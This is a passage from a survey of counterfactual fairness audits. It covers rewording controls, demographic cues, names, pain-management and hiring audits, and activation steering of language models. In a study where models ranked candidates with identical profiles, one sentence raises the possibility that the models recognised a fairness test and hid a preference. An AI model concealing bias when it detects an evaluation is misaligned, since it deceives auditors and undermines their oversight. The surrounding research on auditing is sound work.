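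*Agentic generation* adds a loop in which a model revises its own output. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, used it to change race in two tables, one of children with suspected urinary infections and the other of criminal defendants. A small language model proposes a new record, a program checks that the values are permitted, and the model can revise the record up to five times. They prompted the model to adjust only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. They also created a second set of comparators by attribute switching.

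They then compared the language model's records with causal relationships that an algorithm had inferred from the data. They found that 32% of the records in the medical table and 23% in the criminal justice table violated at least one of these relationships. The inferred relationships may be wrong, so these aren't true error rates. The researchers discarded the records with violations, leaving 271 of 398 medical pairs.

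Their prompt also asks for "minimal, realistic, actionable feature changes", although actionability matters only for counterfactual explanations. The framework could in principle handle text, but Anderson and colleagues tested it only on tables. It is much easier for a program to check that a number of past offences isn't negative than to check whether a man would have taken Helen's year of leave.

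### Leaving traces or changing the content

When auditors rewrite a text to change a protected attribute, a minimal edit leaves traces of the person's original identity, while a full rewrite can change content that ought to affect the decision.

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured the traces of gender that remain after words are swapped in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*. They took 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical training programme, masked the names and replaced every male word on a list with its female equivalent, which turned the men's letters into counterfactuals. They then trained language models to guess each applicant's real sex from the altered text.

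The best accuracy was 68%, slightly lower than always guessing "male" would have achieved, because 69% of the letters were for men. The models still did better than chance on a score that gives both sexes equal weight. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" were more typical of letters for women. Some information about sex remained even after the researchers removed the most revealing words.

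If the audited model picks up these traces, it may still treat the "female" version partly as a man's letter, and the audit will underestimate its bias. But removing the traces can change what the letter says about the applicant. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes a method that alters gender in a language model's internal representation of a text and then converts the result back into words. One version of the method overused stereotypical markers of the new gender, and changes towards the masculine added more words about action, authority and success. If this happened in a reference letter, the man's version would describe a stronger candidate.

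The minimal edit corresponds to the all-else-equal comparator, and the full rewrite attempts the adjusted one. The full rewrite often fails because an adjusted comparator should include only the changes that follow from the protected attribute, while a language model also adds details typical of the other group. Henry's extra year of work belongs in an adjusted record only if Helen would have worked through that year as a man, and the same test applies to his rugby. In a structural causal model these assumptions are explicit, but an auditor using a rewriting model has to infer them from the finished text.

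These decisions can change an audit's result, as Helen's leave shows. Henry's résumé could include a year of paternity leave, an unexplained gap or no gap. The first version tests whether the model treats mothers and fathers differently. The second compares a mother with someone who was away for an unknown reason, and the third compares her with a man who kept working. A model that deducts points for any year out of work would score Helen the same as the first two Henrys and lower than the third.

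One response is to change the cues in stages. *EQUITRIAGE* includes one version that changes only the recorded sex and pronouns, producing "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another that also changes the name. For Helen, an auditor could first change the name and pronouns, then the college and team, and finally the leave, and report the stage at which the decision changes. Some intermediate versions will be odd, such as a man at a women's college, so a change in the decision that appears at one stage and disappears at the next is weak evidence.

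Auditors can also write both résumés from scratch and confine the cues to one section. *Beyond the Name* (2026) does this with 620 versions of 20 invented résumés, in which all the text before that section is identical. This controls the content well, but because the applicants are invented, it can't show how the model would have treated Helen.

### Editing faces

Auditing systems that interpret photographs requires counterfactual images, and the auditor must also decide what else should change with the attribute. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses an image model to change a person's apparent race or gender while keeping their clothes, body, pose and background. The hairstyle may change if the new face would otherwise look incoherent. This is close to an all-else-equal comparison, but it can put a man's face on a body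 that looks female. The researchers therefore repeated one test using only images in which face and body matched, and the gender differences persisted.

It is harder to decide whether a counterfactual should change hair and make-up than whether it should change the background. If women in the photographs tend to have long hair and wear lipstick, an image-editing model trained on similar pictures may change these along with the face. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) treats hair length as correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it, so a counterfactual should leave it unchanged. To test whether classifiers relied on hair length, the researchers changed only the hair in 160 photographs. They painted rough strokes where hair should appear or disappear, and a diffusion model filled in the details. Someone who thinks social expectations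 about sex cause women to grow their hair would want an adjusted comparator with different hair.

A causal image generator makes this choice explicit by following the three steps of a structural causal model. An encoder first compresses the photograph, together with a list of attributes such as hair colour and skin tone, into a code that should capture everything the list leaves out. The auditor then changes one attribute and uses a causal graph, which the auditor also supplies, to update any others that depend on it. Finally, a generator draws a new image from the code and the updated list. The image is a valid counterfactual only if the graph, the equations and both networks are right. Anything missing from the list, such as make-up, may stay the same or change unpredictably.

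Modern image editors produce convincing pictures but also make unrequested changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found lighter skin in 62–71% of edited portraits, depending on the editor. The figure was 72–75% for Indian and Black subjects and 44% for White subjects. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested 40 kinds of edit and found that unwanted changes differed most between demographic groups when the edit was to hair. An auditor who changes a Black woman's apparent sex may therefore also lighten her skin. Editing both images in a pair with the same tool helps only if the tool lightens both equally, so the auditor should measure skin tone in the finished images before comparing the model's outputs.

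## What a changed name, pronoun or dialect measures in a language model

Suppose an auditor avoids every unwanted change described above and alters a single word, turning a medical question about a 54-year-old man into one about a 54-year-old woman. The language model gives a different diagnosis. Language models often change their answers even when a medically irrelevant word is altered, so the patient's sex may not explain the difference. Most audits of language models would still count it as a reaction to sex.

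An auditor can switch the recorded sex in a table in only one way, but in a text the auditor can replace "man" with "woman", "he" with "she" or Greg with Emily. Each replacement also changes how common the words are and which words they usually appear next to. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore call every such edit a *compound treatment*, which combines the protected attribute with a particular wording.

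The assumption that fails here, called *treatment variation irrelevance* in causal inference, is that every version of a treatment has the same effect. It fails for "losing ten kilos" because dieting, surgery and cancer can all cause that weight loss but have very different effects on health. Similarly, if "woman" and "Emily" change a model's answer by different amounts, sex doesn't have a single effect on the model. An auditor can compare the edit with harmless rewording, or try several cues and check whether their effects agree.

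### Rewording as a control

Yang and colleagues use harmless rewording roughly as a drug trial uses a placebo.

1. Change the cue, for example by replacing every male word with its female equivalent, and measure the share of tokens this changes.
2. Have another language model reword the original text without changing its meaning, altering about the same share of tokens. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point.
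3. Give the audited model the original text p, the version with the changed cue p′ and the reworded version p″.
4. For each text i, calculate how much further the cue moved the answer than the rewording did:

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

5. Test whether the average of Δ is above zero.

Here d is the distance between the model's answer probabilities for two texts. It can detect a shift from 95% to 85% confidence even though the answer doesn't flip. Because the test is paired, a text on which the model is generally unstable doesn't count as evidence of bias. For flips, the researchers resample the texts many times and check how often the excess disappears.

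A control edit should reword as much of the text as the edit being tested, because rewording alone can change a model's answers. A small model changed its answer to one question in 6% of cases when 5% of the tokens in 100 patient descriptions were reworded, and in 14% when 60% were. Without a matched control, a one-word change of sex would look harmless compared with a full rewrite, and a model given a heavily edited text would look biased compared with a one-word control.

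They first tried the method on 919 diagnostic questions in which the patient's sex was irrelevant:

| Audited model | Flips after changing gender | Flips after rewording | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Without the last two columns, an auditor would report that the smaller model changed about 137 diagnoses because of the patient's sex. But rewording a sentence also changed about 130. The larger model changed its answers half as often, but changing the patient's sex affected about 13 more answers than rewording did, a wider gap than the smaller model's.

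### Findings that disappear and findings that survive

*The MedPerturb Dataset* reported that changes to a patient's gender or writing style affected language models' triage decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models, three triage questions and four kinds of edit, and compared each edit with rewording on five measures. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all of them for exclamations and other expressive language in the smaller model. None of the tests on gender was significant.

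Even those five results are a little doubtful. Expressive edits often changed more than half the tokens, and the rewording model sometimes failed to change as many as it should have. For gender, 98% of the reworded texts were within the tolerance.

They also compared each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, which show only the randomness in the model's answers. The edit's effect exceeded that randomness in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it didn't exceed the effect of rewording. Running the same prompt several times is therefore too weak a control for attributing a change to gender.

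The evidence is less clear for an older finding about pain treatment. When the researchers repeated a study of the language model GPT-2, they found significant gaps in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and sex, three of them because the model denied treatment to Asian men more often. Rewording also had a significant effect in four of the five. This doesn't show that rewording explains the gaps, because two significant effects can differ in size. A direct test for Asian and White men is more convincing, and it found that the gap between them was not significantly larger than the effect of rewording (p = 0.43).

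The method detects strong effects. When the researchers changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after rewording.

It also confirmed a subtler bias in occupational biographies. The paper tested two models on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, each in its original form and with the gender changed, and asked for the person's profession. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce an undecided model's probability from 50% to 38%. The models were rarely undecided, so changing the gender flipped their answers less than one percentage point more often than rewording did. An auditor who counted only flips could easily have missed this consistent bias, which would matter for people whose biographies were borderline.

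### Why staying below the baseline doesn't prove fairness

Flip rates and distances ignore direction. Suppose a model judges 1,000 job applications with these results:

| Edit | Yes becomes no | No becomes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 75 | 75 |
| Man becomes woman | 140 | 10 |

Changing the applicants from men to women and rewording the text each flip 15% of decisions, so comparing flip rates shows no difference between the two edits. But the applicants receive 130 fewer acceptances as women than as men, while rewording leaves the total unchanged. None of the five measures in the triage experiment records whether men or women gained. The regression used for the biographies does, and auditors should use a similar method whenever an answer can be better or worse for the person.

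Small samples are another problem. With 100 patient descriptions, an excess of 17 percentage points in flips reached significance, but one of 6 points did not. The distances were more sensitive. Rewording can also accidentally change a text's meaning, for instance by making the patient in a medical note sound less reliable. This would inflate the control and make a real effect of gender harder to detect. Yang and colleagues say that a null result means the edit was indistinguishable from the control, not that it had no effect.

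An effect larger than the control's shows that changing the gendered words matters more than an ordinary change of words, but other gendered words might have given a different result.

### Different cues for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how much the choice of cue matters. They expanded 501 requests for medical, salary and legal advice into 14,440, none of which should get a different answer because of the user's race or sex. They then added four kinds of cue:

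- a note with the user's first name, such as Tyrone
- a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English (AAVE)
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real user from the group
- a note stating, for example, that the user is a Black male

With many versions of most cues, this came to 14.8 million prompts, which the researchers gave to three models. For each request, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one, then correlated these shifts across requests. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same cue, but only 0.66 between different cues for the same race. The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race it was meant to signal.

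The models could have treated the two races differently despite the 0.98 correlation, because correlation ignores constant differences. It would be exactly 1 if a model recommended $2,000 less to Black users on every request. The researchers therefore calculated the gaps separately, and these were no more stable. For race, at least two cues gave clear gaps in opposite directions in 8 of the 9 combinations of task and model. An auditor using a single cue would have found a different direction from most of the other cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for sex.

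These figures make the gaps sound larger than they are. Most gaps for names and conversations were close to zero, and with so many prompts, even a negligible difference can be statistically significant. The majority of cues isn't necessarily right, either. But an auditor who reports a small gap from one list of names can't assume that the gap will have the same sign for dialect.

This is partly because the models often fail to connect the cue with the group. The table shows how often two of them guessed that the user was Black when given a cue meant to indicate this.

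| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

A model might still react to a name without naming a race when asked, so these guesses don't directly show what drives its answers. The third model, OLMo 2, never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet its gaps for dialect were the largest of any model, up to 8% in either direction. It was probably reacting to the form of the sentences. AAVE also made requests easier to read, while earlier conversations made them harder, and reading difficulty predicted the answer in all nine combinations.

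Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with six cues and seven models. Average answers correlated strongly across cues, but differences between groups depended on the cue and were generally larger when the prompt stated the attribute outright.

### What a name carries

Names, a common cue, have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients that contained no demographic information, then attached names such as Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez. They asked ten volunteers to rate all 30 names without the profiles.

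The volunteers recognised the intended race every time and the intended sex 97% of the time. They also associated the names with other traits, reading Black names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings and White names in none. They rated Black names less familiar (3.01) than White and Hispanic names (3.95). They took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings, but never people with Black or White names. If a model gives Jose Rodriguez a lower score than Greg Walsh, the difference may therefore reflect his ethnicity, his supposed birthplace or both.

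Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers are a small and unrepresentative panel, but language models are not an easy replacement. Four models agreed perfectly about race, but on status one classified 93% of Black names as lower status and another classified none that way.

Confounding can affect surprising results as well as expected ones. In the four hiring tests with a statistically reliable difference between groups, names for White men received the lowest scores, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Volunteers found these names harder than average to pronounce, and Geoffrey Schroeder hardest of all, so pronunciation could have caused the low scores. The researchers had assumed that White names would be easiest to pronounce, which would have ruled this out. When they removed everyone called Schroeder, White men still scored lowest in three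 of the four tests, and the effect grew in two. This is some evidence against pronunciation as the explanation, but the check covered only one surname.

Morla and colleagues conclude that any gap they find is a response to everything the name signals, including social class as well as race. To separate the two, an auditor would need Black and White names that people associate with the same social class, and would have to test those associations before the audit.

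Some groups have no distinctive names. Weeber and colleagues used names common to both sexes to represent non-binary people, then relabelled the group "unisex" because a person with such a name is not necessarily non-binary.

### Effects of the audit itself

How an auditor asks and scores the questions can also create or hide a gap. Morla and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in their own earlier draft. They had compared the spread between the highest and lowest scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial disparity.

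But six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. If scores vary normally with standard deviation σ and there is no bias, the expected spread is 2.53σ for six scores and 1.13σ for two:

2.53σ / 1.13σ ≈ 2.25

Nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing the spread across six numbers with the spread across two. The correct control is the spread across six runs of the same prompt.

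Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the format of the question affects the result. In an earlier benchmark about charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, using name-free profiles from AgentFairBench and asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings of four candidates.

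The reversal didn't appear in hiring, lending or medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which was about half the published advantage and not significant after correction. In rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.11 positions. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in standardised terms, though the data can't show that it was reliably larger.

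Side-by-side comparisons of identical profiles also failed to reveal whether the models had a preference. When four candidates differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. The models may have recognised a fairness test and hidden a preference, or they may have tied the candidates because the instructions permitted ties and nothing relevant distinguished them. They also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing names with profiles of different quality. When asked in an open question what such a mixed request was for, the models called it a fairness test 2% of the time, compared with 89% for identical profiles.

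In one part of the study, differences between applications almost produced a false finding. Black names appeared to receive ratings 0.32 points lower after the wording of the instructions changed, but in that subset they had been attached to weaker applications than the other names. On applications that both groups shared, the new wording changed the gap by only 0.01 points.

The study's title overstates its results, since the rating, decision and ranking formats all led to the same null finding. The study is more useful for its checks on what the method can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings, and their method measured a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. In hiring, extra data let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest ranking penalty in the aid benchmark. They couldn't rule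 this out in lending or triage, so "no significant difference" is a much weaker finding there.

### A pain-management audit built around these problems

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* compared eight combinations of race and sex, either stated outright or signalled by a name, across 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as step-by-step reasoning turned on. The models rated a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend an opioid.

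In a pilot test, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. A copied rating can't differ by race, so the researchers replaced it with a description of the patient's behaviour.

The main tests used two names per group on six cases written for the study, and ten names per group on 50 cases written by clinicians. One model, Gemma 3, rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The average difference was 0.133 points when the White patient was named Greg Baker, but 0.010 when he was named Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg's name might have reported that the model gives less weight to White men's pain. The difference between the two names is small and the researchers didn't test it formally, so it may be due to chance.

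Where possible, they also gave both members of an audit pair the same *random seed*, a number that fixes the model's random choices, so that fewer answers would differ by chance. For comparison, they ran identical prompts with different seeds. Sharing a seed made no difference in about half the configurations that accepted one.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. A non-significant result doesn't rule out a meaningful gap, so the researchers used *equivalence tests*, which check whether the data rule out any gap larger than a chosen margin. On the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise. Nine of 238 differences in how often the model offered an opioid could have exceeded 10 percentage points,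 and the first part of the study had only six cases, too few to exclude gaps of 20 points.

Six differences remained significant after a less strict correction within a single configuration. All favoured Black patients, and all came from prompts that stated the patient's race. The study had no reworded control, so these differences may partly be a reaction to the particular words that changed. The missing control matters less for the null findings, because it would mainly have guarded against false positives. Responses also varied far more between models than between patients. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's, so a result for one configuration is weak evidence about another.

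### The case for testing the whole bundle

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that apparent race and gender effects are better understood as responses to particular signals. Defenders of cue-based audits can agree and add that deployed models receive these signals. Weeber and colleagues point out that a chatbot may have a user's name in its metadata and, after the first message, always has the conversation so far. People rarely state their race. If a chatbot gives worse legal advice to people who write in AAVE, they are worse off whether or not it has inferred that they are Black.

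This resembles indirect discrimination, and the harm to the group depends on how common the cue is. Suppose a dialect lowers approval rates by 5 percentage points, and 40% of Black applicants and 2% of White applicants use it. The resulting gap between the groups is

(0.40 − 0.02) × 5 = 1.9 percentage points

An audit that translates every request into AAVE measures the 5, not the 1.9. It may measure even the 5 inaccurately if the translations differ from how people write to chatbots.

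Realistic cues vary in topic as well as language. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, put advice questions after real conversations whose users had described themselves. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Individual conversations could move the recommendation by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation was the best predictor of the advice and acted partly as a proxy for the user's group. Controlling for topic would therefore remove a confounder, but also one route by which groups come to receive different advice.

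A model's reaction to names could also be harmful without favouring any group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary ended with a sentence on how well the applicant fitted the job. When another model scored the applicants from that sentence alone, its scores did not detectably favour any race or sex. But in 14% of cases the same applicant's score varied by at least 2 points out of 10 depending on the name, compared with 5% when the model scored the résumé itself.

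The researchers argue that it is wrong to reject people arbitrarily, even if every group suffers equally. That is a persuasive complaint about the system, but it isn't clearly one about race. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the closing sentence, a second run with the *same* name also did so. Nghiem and colleagues call this instability a violation of counterfactual fairness, but that criterion compares probabilities, and two random answers can differ even when their probabilities are equal. Averaging several runs would reduce arbitrary variation but would not remove a consistent penalty for Black names.

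### The claim each design supports

Much of the disagreement disappears once the auditor states what they are claiming. To claim that a model responds to gender specifically, they need a control that rewords the text without changing the gender. If the claim is that women get worse results, they need to know the direction of the differences, and it doesn't matter much whether rewording would have changed as many outputs.

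| What the auditor does | What a difference supports |
|---|---|
| Changes one cue and counts flips | The answers to these texts are unstable |
| Also repeats the unchanged prompts | The edit changes answers more often than random sampling does |
| Also rewords the texts by the same amount | The cue's wording matters more than ordinary wording |
| Measures direction, with many texts and several names per group | People with such names do better or worse on average in this task |
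| Finds the same direction with names, dialect and explicit statements | The result is less likely to be peculiar to one cue |
| Uses real users' cues as often as they occur | One group does better or worse in practice, for whatever reason |

A claim of no difference needs a margin small enough that any gap within it would be acceptable. The claim covers only the cues and configurations that the auditor tested.

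Most rows concern averages over many texts, so they don't show whether the model would have treated one particular applicant differently. As a possible extension, Yang and colleagues suggest comparing an edit with a range of acceptable rewordings instead of just one. For Helen Marsh's résumé, an auditor could write 100 rewordings with her name and pronouns, and the same 100 with Henry's. If the model accepted 52 of Helen's and 71 of Henry's, that would be much better evidence than a single flip. It would still be evidence only about the name Henry and the word "he", and the auditor would need to test other male names to know whether Henry was another Greg Baker.

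## Tests that do not need a whole counterfactual person

To compare Helen Marsh with Henry, an auditor still has to write Henry's résumé and decide what happens to her year of leave. Some methods avoid this by measuring only how strongly the model's output responds to the signs of sex in Helen's own file, but they don't show how the model would have treated Henry.

### Comparing derivatives

Two papers from 2022 used derivatives, which measure how fast an output changes as an input changes. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, require the output of a model f to be almost unaffected by a small change in the protected attribute c:

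|∂f/∂c| ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance. This derivative combines how the output responds to each feature with how each feature responds to c. An auditor who has the model can compute the first part, but the second is the salary penalty problem again. fAux gets around it by training an *auxiliary model* q to predict c from the other features. It then uses the change in features that alters q's prediction fastest, and the test becomes

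|∇f · ∇q| / |∇q|² ≤ δ

where ∇f and ∇q list each model's derivatives, one per feature. Roughly speaking, a model fails if small changes that make a woman's file look more like a man's also change her score.

Making her file look male can give a different result from working out what it would contain if she were a man. In the loan society, being a man adds 15,000 to her salary and 5,700 to her balance. Suppose the background factors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20,000 for salary and 2,000 for balance. Men then have slightly larger balances than women with the same salary, so a good auxiliary model treats a high balance relative to salary as the main sign that a file belongs to a man. The quickest way to make her file look male is therefore to raise her balance and lower her salary. If the bank scores salary alone, the test would get the direction of the effect wrong.

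Castiglione and colleagues tested fAux on synthetic data with known counterfactuals. They merged pairs of real datasets, using one dataset's label as the outcome and the other's as the protected attribute. The best version of fAux, which scales both lists of derivatives to length 1, had an average precision of 0.82 to 1.00 across eight datasets, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 to 0.88 for FlipTest. Without the scaling, fAux scored 0.31 to 0.62 on the four datasets that blended the features most thoroughly. But scaling discards how strongly the model responds, so a model that barely responds to sex can score as badly as one that responds strongly. fAux did little better than guessing when the planted bias was weak, and it became less reliable when the auxiliary model was inaccurate.

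Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, designed a similar score for monitoring a model in use. It multiplies the sizes of the two derivatives for each feature and adds up the results:

PS(x) = Σ |∂q/∂xᵢ| × |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The monitor raises an alarm when a decision's score is far above the usual level, and it doesn't require data on the person's sex. Because the formula discards signs, the monitor can raise false alarms about a model in which the effects of two proxies cancel out.

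Maughan and colleagues argue that the score will not miss real violations if q captures the correlations with the protected attribute and its derivatives are informative. The second condition can fail for the people whose sex is most obvious. If q outputs a probability p through a sigmoid, as is usual, its derivatives are proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% but 0.001 at p = 99.9%. Two women whom the model treats equally badly could therefore have scores that differ by a factor of 250.

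On census and COMPAS data, fully trained models gave areas under the curve of 0.66 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To calculate these figures, Maughan and colleagues counted a decision as unfair if a second model, trained with attribute-switched copies of the data, disagreed with the first. This reference is doubtful because, as they acknowledge, the second model could still discriminate through proxies.

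Neither score shows whether a decision would change. In the loan example, every woman has the same derivatives, whether she is 5,000 or 50,000 points below the cut-off.

### Resetting listed proxies

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) measures the effect on the decision directly. The audit lists the protected attributes and their known proxies, resets them to the values of the advantaged group, and resubmits the record. The difference between the two scores is the *shift*, and the audit flags the decision if the shift moves the applicant across the cut-off. This takes two queries per applicant and no access to the model's workings.

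Barach tried it on a model he had trained on census data, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. One rejected applicant scored 28.1 as recorded and 66.3 after the reset, enough to be accepted. The audit also lists separate effects for sex, age and race, but for this applicant they add up to only 21.5 points of the 38.2-point increase. These effects are calculated from a separate linear approximation of the model.

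The audit flagged 8.0% of all decisions. Rejections that would have become acceptances made up only 0.9% of all decisions, so the other 7.1% must have been acceptances that would have become rejections. Since the model accepted 12.8% of applicants, more than half of those accepted would have been rejected if given the supposedly advantaged values. Age is the most likely explanation, because Barach counts people over 40 as disadvantaged, although they tend to earn more in census data.

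He reports that the size of the shift identifies flagged decisions with an area under the curve of 0.963. That figure should be high, because the same shift determines which decisions the audit flags. The share of a score that comes from protected features is a more useful comparison, because it ignores the cut-off. Its area under the curve was only 0.265, which is worse than guessing.

The proxies on Barach's list were only sex, race and an indicator for being over 40, so his test is close to attribute switching. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates from 0.08 to 0.45, still below the 0.80 minimum under US regulators' *four-fifths rule*. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features he classed as merit, such as education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes.

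A longer list wouldn't necessarily solve this. In the hair-length simulation, an auditor could add hair length to the list and reset it to a typical man's. But the short-haired women's records would stay the same, so the audit would find no effect. A proxy can also carry legitimate information. Resetting every postcode in a mortgage model removes a clue to race, but it may also remove information about flood risk, and the shift would include both effects.

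### Changing gender inside a language model

Free text may have no column to reset, and when a text-based audit finds no gap, as Vohra and Ravikiran's did, other cues might still have produced one. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) therefore keep the text the same and change how the model represents it. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which each layer updates. *Activation steering* means changing these numbers while the model is running.

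The auditor first has to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, introduced the procedure:

1. Give the model sentences that describe people and ask for the gender of each.
2. Score each sentence by the probability of a female answer minus the probability of a male one. Sentences within 0.05 of zero count as neutral.
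3. Record the model's internal state for each sentence and subtract the average state for neutral sentences.
4. Average the results for female and male sentences separately, giving more weight to stronger scores. Scale both averages to length 1 and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat for every layer, and keep the layer whose direction best separates female from male sentences in a new sample.

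In eight models, positions along the chosen direction had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.98 with the models' own gender scores.

In the audit, the text states no gender, or a neutral one, but the model may still infer one. The method therefore removes whatever gender signal is already present before adding its own. If h is the internal state, h₀ the neutral average and v the gender direction with length 1, the new state is

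h′ = h − [(h − h₀) · v] v + λkv

Suppose that h = (3, 7), h₀ = (1, 5) and v = (1, 0). The existing gender component is 3 − 1 = 2, and removing it leaves (1, 7). With k = 4, setting λ to 1 gives the feminine state (5, 7) and setting it to −1 gives the masculine state (−3, 7). The constant k scales the change to match the model's range on the original sentences.

The auditor runs each text at eleven values of λ from −1 to 1 and fits a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope of this line is the *sensitivity score*, and the model passes if the score is close enough to zero. Since λ spans two units, the output changes by about twice the score from one end to the other. The score averages over all the texts, so opposite effects for different people can cancel out, as they do in group rates.

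### What steering found

Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with ordinary text-based tests on four tasks:

- convicting or acquitting a defendant, and choosing between life and death sentences, from a single utterance in African American or mainstream white English
- classing 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks
- admitting applicants to a university
- answering medical exam questions about patients

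Both methods found little bias in the admissions and medical tasks, which is some evidence that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. They disagreed more about credit. The table gives the effect of being female on the predicted rate of bad credit, in percentage points. The two steering columns use directions from different sets of sentences. (The table omits Qwen2.5, for which the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures.)

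| Model | Sex stated in the text | Strongly gendered names | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

For Llama, stating the applicant's sex made less than a point of difference, while steering gave a score of about five. The researchers checked which was closer to the truth by using names given almost exclusively to girls or boys, which produced a gap of 4.26. This is their best evidence that steering finds reactions that real text can also trigger.

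However, the agreement depends on using the most extreme names. When the researchers included all names that belong to one sex at least 90% of the time, Llama's gap fell to 1.26. Most people would still see these names as clearly male or female, so the larger figure may partly reflect something else about the extreme names, such as ethnicity.

The courtroom results are harder to reconcile. This table shows the effect of being Black on the conviction rate:

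| Model | Dialect | Race stated in the text | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Steering towards "Black" raised the conviction rate in all four models, but stating that the defendant was Black lowered it in all four, so defendants whose files stated this would have been convicted less often, whatever the steering score. Cyberey and colleagues take the consistency between the two columns of steering results as a sign that steering is more reliable. This supports their criticism of text-based tests, whose two columns often differ widely, but two directions found by the same procedure could share the same error. The largest score, for the legal model Saul-7B, also fell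 from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second direction. The researchers suggest this is because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales.

### What else the direction may carry

A gender direction is useful only if it contains gender and little else. The 2025 procedure used sentences about stereotypical traits, so the direction could also include warmth or ambition. Cyberey and colleagues want it to include implicit associations, since a model may discriminate through them. But if a bank's model rewards ambition in everyone, moving an applicant along a direction that includes ambition would change her score partly because of ambition.

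The race direction has a similar problem. Its first version came from tweets and instructions in two dialects, so it may partly represent informal writing. Cyberey and colleagues found many sentences that the models associated with a different race from the one in the dataset.

They respond by checking the other variables in the credit task, calculating the share of the variation in the model's output that each explained with and without steering. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for stating the applicant's sex and 0.07 for adding names, so credit history mattered about as much as before. This is good evidence that steering doesn't disrupt how the model uses the rest of the application, but it can't show that steering changes only the intended attribute. If steering also made every applicant seem equally more ambitious and raised every score by three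 points, all the shares would stay the same.

### Impossible people inside the model

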